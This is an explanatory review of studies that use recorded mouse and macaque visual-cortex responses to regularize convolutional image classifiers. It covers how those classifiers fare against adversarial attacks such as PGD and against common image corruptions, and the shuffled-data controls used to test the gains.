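# Using recorded cortical responses to make image classifiers more robust

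## Robustness, cortical recordings and how one might improve the other

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each apply many small learned filters to the output of the layer before. These networks can match or beat people on clean photographs, but they fail on pictures that give people little trouble, such as photographs with added grain or with pixels that someone has deliberately altered very slightly. Since 2019, several research groups have tried to narrow this gap with data from brains. They record activity in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes input from the eyes, while an animal or a person looks at images. They then train a classifier to make its internal activity resemble the recordings.

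Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are wrong. Neural regularization adds a term to the loss that grows as the pattern of activity an image evokes in one of the network's layers departs from the recorded brain activity. Whether this makes a classifier more robust depends on the test, and researchers use both deliberate attacks and ordinary image distortions.

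### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies it. Take an image $x$ with label $y$, and a network with parameters $\theta$ and loss $L$. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixels.

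An example in grey levels shows how the norms differ. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel by up to eight grey levels at the same time, so a pixel at level 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. In a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, an L2 budget of 1 lets the attacker turn one black pixel white and leave the rest unchanged, or change each of the 1,024 pixels by 1/32, which is about eight grey levels.

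Budgets vary widely between studies. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, allowed eight grey levels on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, allowed a quarter, a half and one grey level, because they wanted to tell 118 mostly weak models apart without driving them all to zero accuracy. The percentage of images still classified correctly under attack therefore means little without the budget. Some experimenters instead search for the smallest change to each image that causes an error and report the median over images, so a larger number means a more robust network.

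In a white-box attack the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget around the original image and then repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

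The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. It moves each pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, then applies the projection $\Pi$, which brings any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. If pixels may change by at most eight grey levels and each step is two, a pixel with an original value of 120 might be randomly set to 123, then move to 125, 127 and 129, which the projection reduces to 128. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the maximum permitted size.

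To justify relying on PGD, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But misleading gradients can make PGD overestimate a model's robustness, a problem called gradient masking. Hoak and colleagues note that evaluators have therefore moved to a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack.

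A black-box attacker lacks the network's parameters and can only query its outputs. The attacker can still build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target, but an attack loses some strength in the transfer. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network to resist attack. It classified 50.0% of images correctly under seven-step PGD with its own gradients, and 64.2% when the same attack used the gradients of an independently trained copy.

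The hardening method is adversarial training, in which the attack becomes part of the training. Formally, one looks for the parameters that minimise the expected value of the attacker's maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

with $\delta$ held within the budget. In practice the experimenter takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each, and updates the network on the altered images with their correct labels. On CIFAR10 Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image, so every update of the network required seven gradient computations beforehand. The result was 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. A network of the same type reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so the protection had a price there as well. Training against the one-step attack did not work at this budget: the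 networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Any rival defence, including one built on brain data, has to be compared with adversarial training. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, argue that adversarial training overfits to the norm used in training and can make a network less robust under other norms. Mądry and colleagues had already reported that a network they trained only against L-infinity changes was also fairly resistant to L2 ones, so the extent of the problem was in dispute from the start.

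### Common corruptions

Most of the images that a deployed classifier has trouble with were degraded by ordinary causes, such as poor focus, fog or heavy file compression, rather than by an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark for such cases. They made it by applying algorithmic distortions to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. It covers 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Other researchers have since made versions for smaller image sets.

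The benchmark tests distribution shift, in which the images in use differ systematically from those in training. The experimenter therefore has to keep the corruptions out of the training set, because a network trained on noisy images will do well on noisy images, and that result is weak evidence of how it will do in fog. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, includes the criticism that ImageNet-C can understate how robust a network would be in use, because it gives the network no chance to adapt when it meets the same corruption repeatedly, as a real camera system might.

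An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, chosen to make the network misclassify it, whereas a corruption usually changes the image far more but isn't designed to fool the network. A network may well become more robust to one and not the other, so researchers who report that brain data "improve robustness" need to say which kind they tested.

The claim that people handle corrupted images better than networks do is fairly well supported. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that standard networks are unusually susceptible, compared with human observers, to white noise, in which each pixel varies independently. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023) states that common corruptions generally have little effect on human object recognition,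 and attributes the gap to a difference in the features that brains and networks learn.

### V1, IT and what the recordings contain

Signals from the eye reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1. Neurons there respond to simple features such as edges and bars at a particular place and orientation, and if the image shifts slightly, different neurons respond. In primates the signals then pass through intermediate areas, including V4, to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, where responses depend less on position and support object recognition. The layers of trained networks follow a loosely similar order. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) recounts the 2014 finding that the later layers of a convolutional network best predict IT responses and the middle layers best predict V4 responses. This gives experimenters a rough guide to which layer to match with which area.

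The recording method determines what they can match. In two-photon imaging, the neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires, and a laser microscope records the glow. This signal is an indirect and slightly delayed measure of firing, but it covers many cells. Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 units at once in mouse V1, choosing mice because they have the genetic tools for recording on that scale. The responses vary considerably from one showing of an image to the next. When the group estimated how similar the responses to two images were, the estimates from single showings correlated at only 0.39 with those averaged over ten showings of each image.

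Electrodes implanted in the cortex record the spikes of nearby neurons with millisecond timing, but they reach few cells. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, needed 32 sessions with two macaques to collect 458 V1 neurons. The IT recordings that Jain and colleagues use come from 168 sites and cover 3,200 images. Spike counts also vary between repeats of the same image. In V1, small eye movements probably add to this variation, because each neuron responds only to a small patch of the image and the movements shift which patch it sees. Safarani and colleagues showed each test image 40 to 50 times per session to average the variation out.

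In humans, researchers mostly have to record from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons, and the blood responds seconds after the neurons do. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It tracks activity in milliseconds but blurs together wide areas of cortex, and the response to a single image is usually smaller than the background activity, so experimenters average over many repeats. Neither method resolves individual neurons, but fMRI at least still provides usable information. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks, trained only on fMRI responses, that accurately predict the activity of several higher visual areas for new images.

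With any of these methods, every image takes recording time, and showing one image ten times leaves time for nine fewer images. One remedy is a predictive model of cortex, a network fitted to the recordings that predicts neurons' responses to an image and gives the same prediction every time. In the mouse data, similarities computed from such models correlated at 0.73 with the averaged ones. A predictive model can also supply responses to images that no animal saw. Safarani and colleagues used theirs to produce targets for their whole classification set. The targets in such experiments are a model's estimates of cortical responses, so the quality of the model limits what the classifier can learn from them.

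### Turning recordings into a training signal

Both forms of training minimise a sum such as $L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{brain}}$, where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the brain data. Researchers must choose how to define $L_{\text{brain}}$.

One option is to match representational similarities. Let $r_i$ be the list of all neurons' responses to image $i$, and $\bar r$ the average over images. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is the cosine

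$$S_{ij} = \frac{(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(r_j-\bar r)}{\|r_i-\bar r\|\,\|r_j-\bar r\|}.$$

Applying the same formula to a layer of the network gives a second table of similarities for the same images, and the loss penalises the difference between the tables. This method doesn't require matching artificial units to neurons, and the two systems can differ in size. Before the work on robustness, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016) used this idea in *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks* to train networks to reproduce the distances between images in another system's representation.

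A common summary of how well two such tables agree is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the responses of one system in a matrix $X$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, put those of the other system in $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. In its linear form

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Written out over pairs of images, the numerator is the sum of the products of the two systems' similarities (here plain dot products, without the division by length), so that CKA is itself a cosine, taken between the two similarity tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either representation or scaling it uniformly leaves the value unchanged, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) sets out. The loss that Li and colleagues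 use comes close to this index as long as no two images are nearly identical or nearly opposite in their responses.

The alternative is to predict the responses themselves. The early layers of the network turn an image into a feature vector $f(x)$. One branch uses this vector to classify the image, and another, the readout, estimates the response of each neuron $a$ as a weighted sum $w_a \cdot f(x) + b_a$. Backpropagating the error in these estimates through the readout changes the shared layers. Safarani and colleagues chose this design, called co-training. The readout is not needed after training.

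Li and colleagues prefer the first option because they think it constrains the network more tightly. A linear readout can compensate for changes in the representation. If the features $f$ are replaced by $Af$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and the weights $w_a$ by $(A^{-1})^\top w_a$, every predicted response stays the same, but the similarities between images can change. Suppose two images have the features (1, 1) and (1, −1), measured from the average image, so their cosine is 0. Stretching the first feature tenfold gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98, yet the readout can keep its predictions the same by dividing its first weight by ten. CKA is sensitive to this kind of stretch because, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out, it is not invariant to invertible linear transformations in general.

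The readout method may also leave the classifier open to attacks, because the shared layers may contain features to which the readout gives no weight. The neural loss doesn't constrain these features, so the classifier can use them even if they are fragile. Similarity matching would penalize such features because they would change the cosines.

The argument is about which solutions each loss allows, and training might reach only some of them. A tighter constraint also makes the network fit everything in the target, including noise and features specific to the species, so it helps only to the extent that the target is worth copying.

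### The co-training hypothesis

In *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019) argue that the brain is worth copying. They start from inductive bias, the combined effect of architecture, learning rule and other choices that determines how a learner generalises. Many different networks fit the same training images equally well, and the inductive bias determines which one training produces. They argue that artificial networks have rather unspecific biases and often rely on patterns that hold only in the training data, while brains generalise across quite drastic changes in their input. Neuroscience could supply better biases by constraining a network's representations and its architecture. The neural co-training hypothesis applies this idea to representations. It holds that a network that learns a task and also learns to predict neural responses will take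 on useful properties of the brain's representation. Safarani and colleagues add that working with representations is also more practical, because too little is known about the brain's circuits to copy them in the detail required.

The hypothesis depends first on the recorded representations being robust. For adversarial attacks, Li and colleagues reason that an adversarial image and its original look the same to an observer, so the neural patterns are probably close together as well. That inference is weaker for V1 than for later areas. Two images can look the same even if V1 responds to them differently, as long as later areas discard the difference, and Jain and colleagues describe V1 as highly sensitive to slight changes in the image. The argument also concerns human observers, while the recordings came from mice. Only experiments can settle whether cortical neurons themselves withstand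 adversarial changes.

Co-training also assumes that robustness transfers to a network trained only on clean images, which is not mathematically guaranteed. The neural loss supplies targets only for images in the training set. A network could match the cortical responses to all of them perfectly and still respond steeply to a small change $\delta$ in a direction the training set doesn't cover, and PGD is a method for finding such directions. Adversarial training avoids this problem by including the altered images in the loss. Co-training relies on generalisation, in the hope that features which reproduce cortical responses to thousands of natural images will also change little under noise or attack. A gain in robustness would not by itself confirm this, because almost any extra loss term constrains a network and may make it somewhat more robust. Many of the experiments therefore include a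 shuffled control, in which the network is trained the same way but with the neural targets assigned to the wrong images.

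## Matching image similarities in mouse V1

In a study presented at the 2019 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Li and colleagues recorded responses in mouse V1 to thousands of photographs and calculated how similar the responses were for each pair. They then trained a classifier to reproduce those similarities in its own layers. The resulting network made far fewer errors on noisy images and was slightly harder to attack. However, about half of the gain against attacks remained when they scrambled the similarities before training.

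### From single responses to a table of similarities

Head-fixed mice, free to run on a treadmill, viewed photographs for half a second each. Each recording session, or scan, used 5,100 ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 36 pixels and converted to greyscale because mice are not sensitive to the colours that matter in human vision. A mouse saw 5,000 of them once and the other 100 ten times, for a total of 6,000 trials and 50 minutes of viewing, excluding pauses. The training target came from eight such scans, recorded on different days and, judging by their labels, from three mice.

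The 100 repeated images show how reliable each neuron is. Let $\rho_{ait}$ be the response of neuron $a$ to image $i$ on showing $t$. The group multiplied each neuron's responses by a signal-to-noise weight

$$w_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{\eta_a}, \qquad \sigma_a^2 = \mathrm{Var}_i\left(\mathbb{E}_t[\rho_{ait}]\right), \qquad \eta_a^2 = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathrm{Var}_t(\rho_{ait})\right].$$

The signal $\sigma_a$ is the spread of the neuron's average responses across images, and the noise $\eta_a$ is the typical spread of its responses across repeats of the same image. If two neurons both have a signal of 2, but the first has a noise of 1 and the second a noise of 4, their weights are 2 and 0.5. The weight enters the similarity of two images twice, once for each image, so the first neuron counts sixteen times as much as the second.

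The group used the weighted responses to compute the cosine similarity of every pair of repeated images. For two different images, they averaged the cosines over all 100 ways to pair a showing of one with a showing of the other. The resulting tables looked much the same across days and across mice. They varied less between scans than estimates from single showings varied within a scan, so it mattered fairly little which neurons the microscope covered. This stability makes it reasonable to combine scans. Different scans record different neurons, so their responses can't be averaged neuron by neuron, but all the tables have the same images in their rows and columns.

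Each mouse saw 5,000 of the images only once, so the group could not average the responses to them over repeated showings. Instead, the group fitted a predictive model to each scan, using a three-layer convolutional network with skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next layer) and a linear readout for the neurons. The model also received the animal's running speed and the position and size of its pupil, to separate the effects of behaviour and eye movements from the effect of the image. The group then replaced every recorded response with the model's prediction, multiplied by $w_a$ and by a second weight, the correlation between the neuron's predicted and recorded responses, so that unreliable or poorly predicted neurons count for little.

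The predictive models' similarities correlate at 0.73 with the averaged similarities of the repeated images, and similarities from single showings correlate at 0.39, corresponding to 53% and 15% shared variance. The figure for the models probably understates their quality a little, because an average over ten showings still contains noise. The models' similarities also cover a wider range than the recorded ones. Noise that is independent between showings lengthens the response vectors without systematically changing their dot products, so it pulls the cosines towards zero. A predictive model removes much of this effect. Li and colleagues consider the wider range an advantage in a training target.

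The check on the repeated images doesn't fully show how good the final target is. The group used those images to evaluate the predictive models, but the target covers the 5,000 other images, which they used to fit the models. A model could have learned some of the noise in the single responses to those 5,000 images, and the group relied on heavy regularization to prevent this. The models are also small convolutional networks, so the target lacks anything in V1 that such a network cannot express, and it may include some of the network's own biases.

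The final target was a 5,000-by-5,000 table of similarities, averaged over the eight scans. It covers about 12.5 million distinct pairs of images.

### The loss and the layer it acts on

The classifier was a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network of 18 layers with shortcuts between them, and its task was to classify greyscale versions of the CIFAR10 photographs. The group trained it on the weighted sum $L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{similarity}}$, with $\alpha = 20$ in the main experiments. For a pair of images $i$ and $j$ the second term is

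$$L_{\text{similarity}} = \left[\operatorname{arctanh}\left(S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij}\right) - \operatorname{arctanh}\left(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij}\right)\right]^2.$$

Here $S^{\text{neural}}_{ij}$ is the entry in the target table and $S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij}$ is the similarity of the same two images in the classifier. The function arctanh maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto the whole number line. Statisticians use it to make the distribution of correlation coefficients nearly normal.

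Suppose the network gives a pair of images a similarity of 0.6 where the mouse table has 0.2. Since arctanh(0.6) is 0.693 and arctanh(0.2) is 0.203, the difference is 0.490 and its square is about 0.24. Multiplied by 20, this adds 4.8 to the loss. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten CIFAR10 categories has a classification loss of only 2.3, so a mismatch of this size strongly affects training. If the network lowers the similarity to 0.5, the penalty halves to 2.4.

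The stretching makes the loss penalize a given gap most heavily for pairs of images to which V1 responds almost identically. Before multiplication by $\alpha$, a network similarity of 0.1 against a target of 0 adds 0.01 to the loss, while 0.9 against a target of 0.8 adds 0.14, about fourteen times as much for the same gap. These pairs may be the most relevant for robustness, since an altered image and its original form such a pair, although the training set contains no altered images.

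It remains to decide in which layer to measure the network's similarity. V1 responds to simple features, which suggests an early layer, but Li and colleagues saw no principled way to pick one in advance. They computed the cosine in five convolutional layers (1, 5, 9, 13 and 17) and took a weighted average,

$$S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij} = \sum_k \gamma_k\, S^{\text{CNN-}k}_{ij}, \qquad \gamma_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \gamma_k = 1.$$

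The weights $\gamma_k$ are trainable and all start at 0.2. If a pair of images has cosines of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in the five layers, the average at the start is 0.6, as in the example. Training can bring this average closer to the target by changing the features in any of the layers or by shifting weight to layers that already match better. A layer that gains weight also receives a larger share of the gradient, which improves its match further. In practice, nearly all the weight usually ended up on a single layer.

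That layer was most often layer 5. The supplement lists the final weights for several values of $\alpha$, averaged over two or three training runs each. At $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = 4$, the weight settled on layer 5 in every run. At $\alpha = 16$, it settled on layer 5 in two of three runs and on layer 9 in the third, and at $\alpha = 32$ the runs were evenly divided between layers 1 and 5. Layers 13 and 17 never kept any weight. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) trained the same kind of network on similarities computed from the images alone, and the weight again settled mostly in early layers.

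Li and colleagues describe the chosen layer as usually the easiest one to adjust, so its selection doesn't show that layer 5 is the network's counterpart of V1. Once the weight has collapsed onto layer 5, the neural loss no longer reaches the twelve convolutional layers after it, and these learn from the classification task alone. Any gain in robustness from the brain data therefore has to start in the first five layers.

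Each training step processed a batch of CIFAR10 photographs for the classification loss and then a batch of image pairs from the mouse experiment, used only for the similarity loss. The two sets of images don't overlap, so an improvement on CIFAR10 means that features learned on the mouse experiment's images carried over to the CIFAR10 photographs. The second batch roughly doubled the training time, to about four and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

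### Accuracy on noisy images

For the first test, the group added Gaussian noise, a random amount drawn separately for each pixel, to the CIFAR10 test images. The highest noise level was 0.08. If this is a standard deviation on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, as is usual, it corresponds to about 20 grey levels. At that level, the unregularized network classified about 20% of the images correctly, and the network regularized with the mouse target classified about 50% correctly. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The regularized network was slightly less accurate on clean images. The accuracies are means over five training runs from different random starting points.

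The effect is large, even though the loss does not involve noise. Attias and colleagues, an independent group, refitted the predictive models on six scans, using the released code and recordings. Their neurally regularized networks were also more robust to Gaussian noise than unregularized ones.

Li and colleagues also used the same loss to train networks on two other targets. One was a table of similarities from a middle layer of VGG19, an older convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. They chose that layer because earlier work had found it the most similar to V1. The other was a shuffled version of the mouse table. Networks trained with either target handled noise better than the unregularized network, but much less well than the one trained on the unshuffled mouse table. The group also compared no regularization, the mouse target and the shuffled target using ResNet34, a deeper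 network, on CIFAR100, which has a hundred categories. The mouse target again did best.

Similarities computed directly from the recordings, without a predictive model, were much less useful. A network trained on them did better than the unregularized one at discernible noise levels, but it improved less than the network trained on the denoised target. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variability of single responses, and the correlation of 0.39 makes that plausible, since a table that noisy already partly resembles a shuffled one. They make the same connection when they suggest treating the shuffled table as the output of a very poor predictive model, which implies that robustness should increase as the predictive model improves.

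Some of the improvement may come from the predictive model rather than the neurons. A small, heavily regularized convolutional network produces smooth responses to images whether or not the neurons do, and such responses may be easier for another convolutional network to imitate. The VGG19 result counts somewhat against this, since those similarities also came from a convolutional network and helped less. A better test, which the paper doesn't include, would use a target from the same three-layer model fitted to meaningless responses.

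The group varied $\alpha$, the strength of the neural term, from 0 to 32. At 2 the network behaved almost the same as an unregularized one, and its accuracy on noisy images then rose steadily as $\alpha$ increased. Each of these runs used similarities from only one scan, yet the network trained at $\alpha = 16$ performed much like the main one, which used the average of eight scans. The method may therefore need little recording, perhaps about an hour with one mouse, which is relevant to whether it can scale. One reviewer questioned this in the reports that NeurIPS (2019) published, because the method involves showing images to animals.

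### Distances to the nearest adversarial example

Li and colleagues measured resistance to attack as the median size of the smallest successful change over 1,000 test images. A weak search finds larger changes than necessary, which makes the network seem more resistant than it is. The group therefore tried many attack settings on every network and kept the most successful.

The L-infinity attack was PGD, with seven step sizes and up to 200 steps. The L2 attack was a gradient-based boundary attack, which starts from an image the network already assigns to a different class. It first searches along the straight line between this image and the original for the point where the network's decision changes. It then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. At each step it uses the gradient of the difference between the network's two highest class scores to estimate the local direction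 of the boundary, then picks the move that most reduces the distance to the original while keeping the pixel values valid. On every network in the study, it found smaller changes than the Carlini and Wagner attack, a leading L2 attack at the time.

| Training target | Median L-infinity distance | In grey levels | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
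| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The mouse target raised the median distance by 36% in L-infinity and by 44% in L2, but both gains are small in absolute terms. For the typical image, a change of less than one grey level per pixel was still enough to fool the best of the four networks. The adversarially trained network that the paper cites for comparison withstood changes more than eight times as large. The gain under noise was much larger. Random noise rarely points in the direction to which a network is most sensitive, while an attack is designed to find that direction, so a network can become much more robust to noise with little improvement against attacks.

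Roughly half of the gain does not seem to require meaningful data. The shuffled mouse table raised the median L-infinity distance by 0.0005 over the unregularized network, and the intact table raised it by 0.0009, so the shuffled control accounts for 56% of the gain. In L2 the share is 50% (0.02 out of 0.04). Both shares are approximate. The L2 distances have only two decimals, so rounding alone could put the L2 share anywhere from a quarter to three quarters.

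A shuffled table can help because it still constrains the network, even though it contains no information about the brain. If the targets are unrelated to the content of the images, the network cannot predict them for pairs it hasn't memorised. It then does best by giving all pairs about the same similarity, equal to the average target on the arctanh scale. This pushes an early layer to spread the images out evenly. It is unclear why features that do this should resist attacks, but the measurements show that they do to some extent.

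The paper describes the control only as a shuffled or random similarity matrix, but it matters how the group shuffled it. If they exchanged the image labels, the matrix still represents a possible arrangement of 5,000 points, with the wrong image at each point. If they scrambled the individual entries, it almost certainly represents no possible arrangement, because image A could be nearly identical to B, and B to C, while A and C were opposites. No network could match such a matrix, so the comparison with the mouse target would be less fair.

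The shuffled control rules out crediting the whole improvement over the unregularized network to the mouse data. The effect of having the right similarities for the right images is the difference between the last two rows of the table, a tenth of a grey level in L-infinity and 0.02 in L2. But the gain shouldn't simply be divided into a generic half and a neural half, because the shuffled and intact targets may make the network robust in different ways, and their effects need not add up. The same value of $\alpha$ can also put different pressure on a network depending on how well it can match the target, so a stricter comparison would tune $\alpha$ separately for each target.

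That remaining difference is evidence that the content of the target matters, but a table of sensible image similarities from a source other than a brain might work as well. Attias and colleagues report equal gains with a target derived from pixel similarities. The VGG19 similarities are also sensible, but they did no better than the shuffled table against attacks, so not every sensible table has what makes the mouse target useful.

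### The wider set of attacks

The supplement reports a broader test of newer versions of three of the networks: the unregularized one, the one with the shuffled target and the one with the mouse target. The group had by then improved the predictive model used for the mouse target and given reliable neurons still more weight. They added two norms: L0, which counts the changed pixels, and L1, which sums the sizes of the changes. They ran seven kinds of attack, repeated each five times at every setting, and kept the smallest successful change for each image.

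The supplement is inconsistent about the norms in which the neural target increased robustness. Its text lists L1, L2 and L-infinity, but the caption of the results figure lists L0, L1 and L-infinity.

The discrepancy affects an argument about gradient masking. Li and colleagues write that masking is an unlikely explanation for their gains because the L0 attacks worked equally well on all three networks. If misleading gradients were protecting the regularized network, the L0 attacks should also have been less effective against it, since several of them use gradients. This argument requires that there was no gain in L0, so it fails if the caption is right. The text is more likely to be correct, since it fits both the argument and the L2 gain in the main experiment. Even if the text is correct, the argument is indirect and supports the L2 and L-infinity results less firmly than attacks designed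 to get around masked gradients would.

### What the mouse data might contribute

Li and colleagues say the most important open question is which aspects of the neural representation make their method work. One of the NeurIPS reviewers also asked what the mouse similarity table encodes that an ordinary network lacks, and proposed training a network on the similarity loss alone to see where its representation fails. The reviewer also questioned the choice of mice, saying they have poor eyesight and make little use of it. Li and colleagues answer that vision is still one of the animal's main senses, but that they chose mice mainly for the genetic tools available for large-scale recording.

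The group planned to find the input patterns that most strongly activate units in the regularized networks and the neurons that contribute most to the gain. They wrote that if they could identify the principle behind the gain, they could build it into networks directly, without large-scale recordings. Several of them later proposed, in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, that the gain comes partly from a preference for coarse detail that the network picks up from the neural data. In 2019 the group also conjectured that matching the similarities in higher visual areas beyond V1 would further improve robustness and generalisation.

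## Co-training on macaque V1 and testing on image corruptions

Safarani and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) tested their network on 14 common corruptions, whereas Li and colleagues had tested theirs on only one kind of noise. Safarani's team recorded from macaques, whose visual cortex is far more like a human's than a mouse's is, and trained the network to predict the neurons' responses instead of matching similarities between images. The co-trained network was more accurate than an ordinary one on nine of the 14 corruptions, but about three percentage points less accurate on clean images. Shuffled responses gave no benefit.

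### From 458 neurons to targets for 100,000 images

Each monkey kept its gaze on a small red spot while greyscale ImageNet photographs appeared in the part of the screen to which the recorded V1 neurons respond. Each trial consisted of 15 photographs shown back to back for 120 milliseconds each, and a session had about 1,000 trials. The group counted each neuron's spikes from 40 to 160 milliseconds after an image appeared, to allow for the time signals take to reach V1. They used 24,000 photographs to fit a model that predicts the responses of the 458 neurons, and tested it on another 75 photographs.

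The classification task was a greyscale version of tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 categories. The group used their predictive model, the Monkey Predictor, to estimate the 458 responses to each image. Every training image therefore had both a category label and neural targets, whereas the mouse study used separate sets of images for the two.

The classifier was a VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers. The two tasks shared the first five, up to conv-3-1, the layer that earlier work had found best for predicting V1 responses. A readout from that layer estimated each neuron's spike count. The other eleven convolutional layers led to the category label and learned only from classification, as the later layers usually did in the mouse experiments.

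Safarani and colleagues also had to decide how large the images should be relative to the monkeys' field of view. They fitted the early layers to the recordings at several resolutions, froze those layers and trained the rest of the network to classify. The lowest resolutions gave the highest classification accuracy, so they chose 14 pixels per degree of visual angle as the best compromise between predicting the neural responses and classifying images. They therefore chose the neural target partly for its usefulness in classification.

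Li and colleagues set the weight of the neural term by hand. In co-training, the network learns the balance through two extra parameters, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$:

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2} L_{\text{MSE}} + \log\sigma_c + \log\sigma_n.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss and $L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the mean squared error of the predicted responses. A larger $\sigma$ reduces the weight of its task, and the logarithms stop both $\sigma$ values from growing without limit. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best values, $\sigma_c^2 = 2L_{\text{CE}}$ and $\sigma_n^2 = L_{\text{MSE}}$. If the classification loss is 2 and the neural error is 0.5, the weights are 1/4 and 1, and each weighted term equals 0.5. If the neural error falls to 0.05, its weight rises to 10 and the term is 0.5 again. With the best $\sigma$ values, minimising $L$ is the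 same as minimising $\tfrac12\log L_{\text{CE}} + \tfrac12\log L_{\text{MSE}}$, so halving either loss reduces $L$ by the same amount.

### The Oracle and the shuffled control

The study has six models, the five classifiers it compares and the Monkey Predictor. MTL stands for multi-task learning, which is training one network on several tasks. Each accuracy is the mean over five training runs.

| Network | Images for classification | Neural targets | Accuracy on clean images |
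|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Clean | None | 49.3% |
| Oracle | Clean and corrupted | None | 52.3% |
| MTL-Oracle | Clean | Responses derived from the Oracle | 49.6% |
| MTL-Monkey | Clean | Monkey Predictor's responses | 46.3% |
| MTL-Shuffled | Clean | Monkey Predictor's responses, shuffled | 44.7% |

The Oracle shows how much robustness the first five layers can provide. The group trained it on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, using the same 14 corruptions as the test. An extra loss penalised differences between the conv-3-1 outputs for differently corrupted versions of the same photograph. The group then froze the layers up to conv-3-1, reset the later ones and retrained them on clean images alone, so that the robustness would come from the early layers.

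They used MTL-Oracle to test whether co-training can transfer such robustness. They attached a readout to the frozen Oracle, trained it briefly to predict the V1 recordings, and collected its outputs for the clean tiny ImageNet images. They then trained a new network to classify those images and predict the readout's outputs. The new network performed close to the Oracle on most corruptions, although its own training included no corrupted images.

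This result partly answers the worry that targets for clean images leave a network's behaviour on altered ones unconstrained. But the Oracle is a favourable case, because its early layers have the same architecture as the new network's. Some set of parameters therefore reproduces the Oracle's responses exactly, and a network that learns those parameters also acquires its robustness. There is no such guarantee for a monkey's responses. MTL-Oracle also lost no accuracy on clean images, so the three points that MTL-Monkey lost probably come from the V1 targets rather than from adding a second task.

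For MTL-Shuffled, the group shuffled the responses across images for all neurons. This is a weaker control than the shuffled table in the mouse study. When responses are unrelated to the images, the network's best prediction for an image it hasn't memorised is each neuron's average response. The readout can produce that average with a constant, so the shared layers don't need to change. A shuffled similarity table does affect the shared layers, because they have to spread the images out to match it. The learned weights make the MTL-Shuffled control weaker still, because an error that stays high increases $\sigma_n$ and so lowers the weight of the neural task.

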